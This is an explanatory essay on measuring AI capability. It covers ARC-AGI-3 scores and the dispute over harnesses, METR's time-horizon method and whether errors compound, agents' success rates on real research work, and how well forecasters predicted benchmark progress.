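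ARC Prize sets the baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number did. Leaving out those who got stuck makes the baseline somewhat more demanding than a median of everyone who tried.

At launch, the second-best player set the baseline. ARC Prize changed this in April 2026 because an early choice in at least one level could make the lowest number of actions unreachable, so a lucky player could set a standard that others could not match. At the same time, it raised the cap on each level's score from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would no longer ruin the score of an otherwise excellent game.

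ARC Prize estimates that the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point. They can raise a model's score on a single level much more if it plays about as well as people. For example, if the second-best player took 10 actions, the median player 15 and the model 12, the model would score 69% under the old rules and 115% under the new ones.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

Two harnesses produced most of the scores below. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that a company built for its own model. For OpenAI's models, it preserves the hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises older material when the record gets too long.

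| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | With the company's own features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own run) |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

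The Standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's table doesn't list the harness used for Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it must have been different from the one used in the Standard run. ARC Prize never uses the public games for its official scores, but OpenAI may have used those games in its own run.

Claude Opus 5 showed the first sign of a large improvement. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model completed five public games that no model had beaten before. Six weeks later, GPT-6 Astra more than doubled Claude Opus 5's score on the Standard harness.

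Teams in the ARC Prize competition build systems for the benchmark. In the results announced on 4 December, Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. Fields Model, an entry by the researcher Yi-Chia Chen, finished 1.40 points behind, according to the winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. The best entry in a small preview contest in 2025 had scored 12.58%. Chen also won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, and three other teams passed the 85% mark, which had gone unclaimed since 2024.

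These systems have to run offline and their code is public, which makes the results easy to examine. But the teams designed them for this format, so their scores are weaker evidence of general ability than a high score from a general-purpose model.

### Which harness gives the fair score?

ARC Prize's original policy was to report official scores without any harness, because it held that a generally intelligent system should not need outside help to approach a new task. It also had some evidence that a harness can make scores misleading. A harness that Duke University researchers developed on a few of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another.

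OpenAI challenged the policy in July. In the official setup, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action. When OpenAI reran the model with its reasoning preserved between moves and long records summarised, the score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a further disagreement over whether ARC Prize used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If it did, the comparison with Claude Opus 5 was unfair to OpenAI.

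Chollet's reply gave up part of the original position. He still rejected harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged that different settings make it harder to compare companies, and asked that they report the settings and the cost. Since September, ARC Prize has published both scores. These are its results for GPT-6 Astra at different levels of reasoning effort:

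| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra did far better in the adapter with reasoning switched off (bottom row) than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Constantin also criticises the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses.

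That criticism is correct, but the headline is overstated. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored only 38.3% when OpenAI gave it similar help. The two models are 55 points apart on the Standard harness and about 62 points apart with OpenAI's features, so most of the improvement between July and September must have come from the model itself.

The adapter also seems closer to the conditions people had, because a human player remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. In the Standard harness, a model that reasons privately is more like a player who forgets everything between moves except what is in a notebook. The Duke experiment doesn't give much reason to reject the adapter either, because the adapter contains no strategy for these games.

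The notebook might also explain why Astra scored lower with a little reasoning than with none. With reasoning off, the model has to do any thinking in its visible reply, which the Standard harness carries forward. At low effort, it may do more of its thinking in the hidden part, which the harness discards. ARC Prize doesn't test this explanation, but if it's right, the Standard score partly measures note-taking.

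The Standard score is still worth publishing because every company's model runs under the same conditions, and because deciding what to write down is a useful ability in itself. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the Standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter.

*Schema* (2026) goes further than the adapter, with a harness in which a model writes the rules of a game as a program, checks them and uses them to plan. The paper reports human-level action efficiency and concludes that frontier models can understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use what they know. Removing parts of the system one at a time showed that planning ahead reduced the number of actions. This is evidence that the models succeed partly by planning, not only by guessing the rules better.

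### How Astra played

In the run at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the same run, it used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level.

The benchmark score doesn't reflect most of this lead because each level's score is capped at 115%. A model that uses half as many actions as the median player gets the same score as one that improves on the median by much less. Credit above 100% can also make up for a slow level elsewhere in the same game, so a model can score 100% without beating the median player on every level. ARC-AGI-3 is now close to saturated for the best models in their own harnesses, and only action counts can still show whether one plays better than another.

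Astra kept track of the games in a shorthand it made up as it played. In s5i5, a game with coloured parts that change length, one note was `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`. The numbers after the verbs stand for colours, so this is a plan to extend the colour 8 part to length 3, then retract the colour 10 part to length 2, then shorten the colour 8 part to length 1. Other notes recorded where to click for each operation. In a different game, Astra wrote down the turn number, its position, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing.

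These notes serve the same purpose as a PDDL state and action list, but Astra had to discover the facts and actions itself. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 had already translated games into algebra in July and worked out equations for reflections.

In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For tu93, the maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and one for the patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats this as a result for the model and its tools together.

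ARC Prize reviewed runs from the best models and found that the models tend either to miss how a game works or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as people. Success therefore seems to depend mainly on finding the rules. Carrying out a plan is less of a problem here than in the Tower of Hanoi tests, perhaps because the player sees the result of each move and can correct mistakes.

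ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, while Astra's best run cost about $342 per game ($18,817 for the 55 semi-private games).

Astra's lead is also over ordinary people who were new to the games. A designer of puzzle games, or someone who plays them every day, might need far fewer actions than the median tester. The ARC-AGI-3 paper records the fewest actions any first-time player took on each level, and comparing Astra with that figure would be a stricter test. That figure still wouldn't be an expert baseline, because it combines the best results of different members of the public.

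### Do the gains carry over to other games?

Opus 5 was developed after ARC-AGI-3's format became public, so Anthropic could have trained it on similar games. The Decoder considers this plausible but has no evidence that Anthropic did so. The hidden games protect against memorised solutions, but not fully against a developer who trains a model on thousands of generated imitations. ARC Prize suspects this happened, deliberately or not, with its static puzzles.

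Results from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, give this concern some support. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Kimi K3 and Fable 5, and improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on the genre, though Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. The results predate GPT-6 Astra.

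AutumnBench tests understanding of an unfamiliar world more broadly than ARC-AGI-3 does. Warrier and colleagues, whose kitchen example introduced this kind of planning, published it in October 2025. It has 129 tasks across 43 small grid worlds, which include simulations of growing plants and sandcastles. Nineteen of the worlds involve chance. Players first explore a world with no goal or reward. They then face three tasks in a changed version of it: predicting a hidden part of the screen, reaching a stated goal, and noticing when a rule has changed. A model that has only learned how to win one game would do badly at these tasks.

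People did much better than the models tested, which included Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. PPC Land reports a human score of 0.935 out of 1. That is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem by members of the public, whereas the ARC-AGI-3 baseline is the median among those who finished. These different human baselines account for part of the difference between the two benchmarks' results, but not for the tasks that models failed completely.

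The planning tasks varied a lot in difficulty. A program that chose its actions at random reached the goal about 40% of the time on average. It always succeeded in nine worlds and never in 13, so success in the easiest worlds is poor evidence of planning.

People spent about an eighth of their actions resetting the world, which lets a player repeat an experiment from the same starting point. The models reset less often and seemed to overlook that resetting, or waiting to see what happens, can be informative. They also tended to keep a rule they had learned even after new observations contradicted it. In the evidence-gathering game, too, the models' weak point was choosing what to look at.

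More computing power improved the models' results in only 25 of the 43 worlds. Warrier and colleagues concluded that models needed to get better at designing experiments and revising their beliefs. Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that models have since improved at both. It used half as many actions as the median player, which it could hardly have done if it explored badly. But ARC-AGI-3's games are predictable and have fixed goals, while AutumnBench also includes chance and rules that change without warning. The human lead on AutumnBench was measured against models from 2025, and only testing newer models on the same tasks could show how much of it remains.

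## How long a task can a model carry through?

People usually make progress in an ARC-AGI-3 game within minutes, but paid work often takes hours or days, which gives a model many more chances to go wrong. METR, a Berkeley group, times programmers on software tasks and uses those times to measure how long a task models can complete. GPT-2 could complete tasks that take a programmer about two seconds. GPT-5 reached about three hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. On real work inside AI companies, though, success rates fall at much shorter task lengths.

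### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR states each time horizon for a given probability of success, usually 50% or 80%. The hours measure how long the task takes a skilled person, so a model with a 12-hour horizon might finish a 12-hour task in 20 minutes.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. METR first pays people to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person needs four hours and another nine, the task counts as six hours long (the square root of 4 × 9). The original set had 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and the January 2026 version has 228. One eight-hour task is to write custom graphics-chip code that speeds up a program for testing trading strategies.

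Models then attempt the same tasks, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, such as how fast a program runs, METR sets the pass mark at human performance. On its eight-hour research tasks, for example, a model must match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. If P is the chance of success, t the length of the task and h the 50% horizon, the curve is

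ln(P / (1 − P)) = s × log₂(h / t)

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. The slope s is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length.

METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 are about 12 hours at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80%, and these two points determine the whole curve:

1. Twelve hours is 720 minutes, about 10.3 times as long as 70 minutes. That is 3.36 doublings.
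2. At 80%, the odds of success are 4 to 1, so the log-odds are ln 4, or 1.39. At 50%, they are zero.
3. The log-odds therefore fall by 1.39 over 3.36 doublings, which gives a slope of 0.41.
4. A 24-hour task is one doubling longer than 12 hours, so its log-odds are −0.41. The chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^0.41), or about 40%.

Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. The decline is gentler than one would expect if every extra hour of work carried the same risk of failure.

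### What a constant risk of failure would predict

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler model, in which an agent has the same chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. This would happen if a task were a long chain of steps and the agent had to get every step right, with no recovery from mistakes. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing two in a row.

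The two models give very different predictions for Claude Opus 4.6:

| | METR's logistic curve | Constant risk, 12-hour half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Length at which 99% succeed | 19 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Length at which 90% succeed | 18 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| Length at which 80% succeed | 70 minutes | 3 hours 52 minutes |
| Success on a 24-hour task | 40% | 25% |
| Success on a 48-hour task | 30% | 6% |

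If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, a model's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord was writing, METR's figures were 15 and 59 minutes. That is a ratio of 0.25, and its difference from 0.32 is within the noise. For Opus 4.6 the ratio is 0.10. The newer model does worse on short tasks, and better on very long ones, than a constant risk would predict from its 12-hour 50% horizon.

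Ord found a similar pattern in people, who succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant risk of failure, they would have a 6% chance of success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. One possible reason is that people are good at repairing earlier mistakes. Another is that the graph combined people of different abilities.

### Do errors compound?

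*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a curve as flat as Opus 4.6's can't settle whether a model's risk of failure falls as a task goes on, because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. The obvious explanation for the flat curve is that Opus 4.6 also repairs its mistakes, which would make its risk fall. Ord concluded in February 2026 that agents' risk does decline in this way.

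Suppose half of all tasks are hard for a model, with a half-life of four hours, and half are easy, with a half-life of 96 hours. The risk is constant within every task:

| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 12.5% | 91.7% | 52% |
| 24 hours | 1.6% | 84.1% | 43% |

The average falls from 52% to 43%, almost as gradually as Opus 4.6's curve, even though the model's risk of failure never falls as it works. Nearly all the longer tasks it completes are easy ones. Zhao proves that when a curve is this flat, the risk within a task could be falling, constant or rising.

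Running the same task more than once can show whether an agent's risk of failure changes as it works. If the risk is constant, getting through a 12-hour task twice is as likely as getting through a 24-hour task once. In the invented example, the chance of either is 43%. Two 12-hour runs are more likely to both succeed than one 24-hour run if errors compound, because the second half of the long task is then riskier than the first, and less likely if the risk falls as the agent works.

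Zhao applied this test to METR's public data and found no model whose results clearly pointed to a falling risk. In the older of the two data sets, the results for all five leading models, including o3 and GPT-5, pointed to a rising risk. A separate analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, also fits a rising risk. It found that the task length at which four runs in a row all succeed half the time is about 2.4 times shorter than the length for a single run. If the risk were constant, it would be four times shorter.

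This is some evidence that errors do compound, but it is fragile. In the newer data set, nine of ten leading models showed a rising risk when Zhao used all the tasks, but none did when he used only those that METR had timed with people. The method also assumes that a long task is like a short one that continues for longer. The result would look the same if long tasks were harder for a model than their human times suggest. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give models versions of the same task at several lengths, which METR's data don't include.

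The Tower of Hanoi tests came closer to this, because a taller tower is the same task with more moves. Small errors did seem to accumulate in those tests. But a model writing out Hanoi moves gets no feedback, while a programming agent can run its code and fix what breaks.

The differences between tasks are much better established. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data. According to Zhao, they found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the model either succeeded every time or failed every time, compared with the roughly 60% they would have expected if the runs were independent. A 50% horizon of 12 hours therefore means, roughly, that the model can do about half of 12-hour tasks fairly reliably and the other half hardly at all, rather than that it has an even chance on each, so retrying a failed task will often not help.

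### Why the estimate for Opus 4.6 is so uncertain

METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. Assuming the same slope, the model's chance of completing a 24-hour task is between 28% and 65% across that interval. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours.

The interval is this wide because METR had too few hard tasks. To find where a model's success rate passes 50%, it needs plenty of tasks on both sides of that point. The longest tasks take people about 30 hours. One is to fix the control program of a four-wheeled robot so that it follows curves even when its wheels slip. Opus 4.6 solved some of these longest tasks, which left little evidence of where its limit was. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it acknowledged that the set still had relatively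 few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. Adding longer tasks is slow because timing people on them is expensive.

The human times add further uncertainty. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post with public code, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons under different assumptions. METR uses only successful human attempts, which leaves out people who worked for a long time and then failed. Accounting for those attempts increases the estimated task times and raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR hired were systematically faster or slower than typical programmers by about as much as individuals differ from each other, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. The doubling rate changed by less than 10% in all of these variations.

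Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes much further and argues that the benchmark shows almost nothing, partly because the human sample was small and biased. That conclusion is too strong, because the horizon grew by a factor of more than 20,000 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.6, and an error by a factor of 2.3 in either direction hardly affects that. Such an error does matter a good deal to anyone deciding whether a model can do a day's work or half a day's.

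Equal steps on the chart also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models, but that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### METR's update of November 2026

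METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), on 20 November 2026. The full title includes a second finding, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update focused mainly on abilities that could speed up AI research.

The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The horizon is still growing exponentially on work that a program can check. The human times for the added tasks are estimates, which avoids paying programmers for weeks of work but weakens the link to measured human performance. This can matter, since Zhao's conclusion about the newer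 data depended on whether he included tasks with estimated times.

Two of the open-ended tasks call for judgement, and both use human judgement as the standard. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated the quality of philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The models are improving at the first task, though. METR places Claude Opus 5.5's designs "borderline above the bar", while the best designs a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". If none of the designs was useful, the bar must be lower than usefulness, so the designs have improved only from bad to passable. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

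METR has also been trying out measures that don't need a pass mark or a human completion time for every task. In July, it introduced the "expenditure horizon". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this as the budget at which people and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and people are better value above it.

METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates to calculate that people need about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5% respectively, and the expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. METR stresses that the human figure is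 very rough. The two AI models are also now out of date. One of the five tasks in METR's September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 was a low-budget version of the same contest.

Another method measures people and AI working together. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same training program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because every participant had an AI model, the study doesn't show how much faster people work with either model than without AI.

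### How models do on real work

OpenAI has published figures on the research tasks that its own staff hand to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* report of November 2026 estimates how often the agents finish without help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The second group of tasks is twice as long as the first. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, October's 46% success rate would drop to 21% (0.46 squared). The slope of METR's curve for Opus 4.6 implies 36%, almost exactly what OpenAI found. Success on real research therefore seems to decline with length about as gradually as it does on METR's tasks.

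However, the level is much lower. On the same slope, OpenAI's agents would reach 50% success on tasks of a little over two hours, while METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released eight months earlier. OpenAI has confirmed that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original set.

The essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) estimates an even larger gap. It calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for vague requests and faulty tools. The METR-style horizons it uses for comparison are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. The essay derives those horizons from the models' scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than measuring them directly.

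Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers who are new to the task. A specialist may be up to ten times faster, according to the essay, so an eight-hour METR task could be an hour's work for the OpenAI researcher who would otherwise do it. A tenfold difference in speed would shrink a 33-fold gap to about threefold. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. If they hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

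An agent's success depends on the kind of work at least as much as on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It adds that agents need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

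Epoch AI applied a stricter standard in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested whether six models could do its staff's actual tasks well enough for an employee. None met the standard, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on Epoch's capabilities index. This is the most recent evidence that a model can lead on benchmarks and still not replace an employee. However, it comes from one small research organisation, and the result doesn't show whether the models' work needed light editing or a complete rewrite.

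The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, covers a wider range of jobs. Its 240 projects are paid jobs that freelancers had completed in fields such as architecture, video and game development. Human evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept them. The best agent at launch, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. GPT-5 did no better, although it had a three-hour horizon on METR's tasks. Many of the projects require visual design and specialised software, which METR's programming tasks don't test. These agents are more than a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

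*TasteVal* suggests the opposite, although most people would say that choosing AI experiments takes judgement. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing power to match the best attempts by the test's 24 experts, making it 2.3 times as efficient.

### Why tidy and messy tasks give different answers

Claude Opus 5.5 therefore beat experts at choosing experiments but was only borderline at designing AI tests. Quick feedback is a more likely explanation for this than a distinction between "judgement" and "execution". An experiment in TasteVal produces a number that soon shows whether the model's idea worked. A newly designed test produces nothing comparable, and its designer has to anticipate what an experienced researcher would find informative.

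Developers train models using reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a program can recognise success, as it can in mathematics and much of coding. It's much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

Checkable results also help a model while it works. If an agent breaks a program in the second hour and a test fails in the third, it can go back and fix the mistake. If it misunderstands what a client wants, it may not find out until it delivers the project, when everything it did after the misunderstanding depends on it. Errors should therefore compound more in messy work, although nobody has measured this directly.

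Witkin lists several other ways METR's original tasks were simpler than ordinary work, all of which METR had acknowledged: a program could score every task, no other agents were involved, resources were rarely limited, and few tasks penalized a single mistake. Lee adds that in ordinary workplaces it is often unclear what needs doing, goals change, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

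When a task takes an experienced employee eight hours, that figure leaves out the years they spent learning about the company. A newcomer asked to write a program that sorts invoices by date has all the information they need, and anyone can check the result. Explaining why customers have stopped paying on time takes more background. The answer might involve a change to the invoice form, a dispute with one large customer, or a remark somebody made at a meeting. An employee of five years already knows most of this, but a model has only what someone has written down and given it access to.

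The same features make messy work hard to measure. A program can score thousands of invoice-sorting attempts overnight, but someone who knows the company has to read each explanation of the late payments, and two such readers may disagree.

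## Did forecasters foresee these results?

Researchers have collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores since at least 2021, and many have passed their deadlines and can now be graded. Most of these were too low, especially in mathematics. The forecasts that were too high mostly had short deadlines and often followed a sudden jump in scores.

### What a benchmark forecast states

A benchmark forecast gives a score, a date and a range. Someone might predict that the best AI score on a test will be 60% on 31 December, with an 80% chance that it falls between 45% and 75%. If the result is 70%, it is 10 points above the central figure but within the range.

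A forecaster can always get the range right by saying 0% to 100%, so scoring rules reward the probability placed on the actual result. The forecaster above spread 80% of the probability over 30 points, which put about 2.7% on each point inside the range and about 0.3% on each point outside it. A forecaster with no idea would spread the probability evenly over the whole scale, putting 1% on each point. The first forecaster would score better than the second if the result were 70%, but worse if it were 85%.

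Over many forecasts, graders can also check calibration: about 80% of the 80% ranges should contain the result.

### The MATH contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley asked professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool. One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests. The best system at the time could solve 6.9% of them. The forecasters predicted that the best score would be 12.7% in June 2022 and just over 50% in June 2025.

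*AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the result in June 2022 was 50.3%, so AI reached the 2025 forecast three years early. A single deadline is a harsh test of a forecast when progress comes in jumps. Google published this result on the day of the deadline. If it had published a day later, the best score at the deadline would have been about 7%, and the same forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic.

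Scores also rose faster than predicted on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, reaching about 68% against a forecast of 57.1%. They rose somewhat faster than predicted on a video benchmark, but somewhat more slowly on a test of recognising images altered to fool the model.

Careless forecasting doesn't explain the miss on MATH. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score. AI reached 50.3% in 2022, which was around the 75th percentile of that forecast, so the group had seen only about a one-in-four chance of a higher score in 2026. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, but Eli Lifland, one of them, later said the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit.

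Forecasts for the following year were better. Steinhardt registered his own in July 2022, and his *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports that the MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had slightly overestimated progress. The Metaculus crowd was about as accurate. Hypermind's forecasters were close on MATH but again inaccurate on MMLU, where their July 2022 median was 72.5% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

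The rules affected the grade here too. Soon after the deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH by writing and running code, but the contest did not allow calculators. One of the people who set the rules argued that a solver with a calculator can often try a thousand options until one works.

### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which also runs ForecastBench, held a larger exercise in 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened on four AI questions:

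| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes weren't independent, because better language models raise all four scores at once. If they had been, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' estimates, and about 1 in 500 based on the experts'. The table is therefore better evidence of one large surprise about the general pace of progress than of four separate ones.

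The superforecasters erred partly because they hadn't kept up with the news. Steinhardt reports that their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55% in the tournament's first stage, and he attributes this to their failure to predict Google's 50.3% result. That result came out close to the first-stage deadline, and the experts may have heard of it sooner. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the final stage.

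Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, so superforecasters' larger errors on AI don't reflect a general lack of skill. The participants also weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

Individual human forecasters did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no sign that it beat the program.

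### Forecasts for the end of 2025

AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran a survey with a much shorter deadline, and 421 people answered it between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

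Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
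| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, reporting a score of about 24%, up from the previous best of 2%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it, and the two errors largely cancelled out when AI Digest combined the answers. The forecasters had also received OpenAI's figure for o3 as the starting point, but the result used Epoch AI's tests, where o3 scored only about 19%.

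Forecasters predicted higher scores on SWE-bench Verified than models achieved. Some reasoned that scores rise fast once they pass the middle of the scale and that companies were working hard on this test. Both points seem right, and Epoch AI finds it slightly puzzling that the score stopped near 81%. The defective problems that OpenAI later found may explain part of this, but not all of it, because models had collectively solved 87% of the problems.

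Several respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores because these would draw attention to their models' hacking ability. This forecast, which proved wrong, was as much about what companies would disclose as about what models could do.

Respondents' 80% ranges were generally well calibrated. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained the result, with individual benchmarks varying from 70% to 87%. These figures may overstate the group's calibration, since giving a range was optional and fewer than half did so.

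AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' persuasion risk from medium to high. The median respondent gave this a 40% chance. Nobody could grade the answer, because OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework in April 2025.

A more ambitious forecast for the same date failed. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* attracted 293 forecasters and resolved No, with the best score at less than half the required level. The forecasters who considered it unlikely were right, but expecting very fast progress on FrontierMath was not a fringe view in 2025. Epoch AI's reviewer had expected the score to be clearly above 50% by December, and still thinks 75% would have been a reasonable forecast at the time.

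### The expert panel and the mathematics of 2026

FRI has since set up a standing panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, who make precise forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

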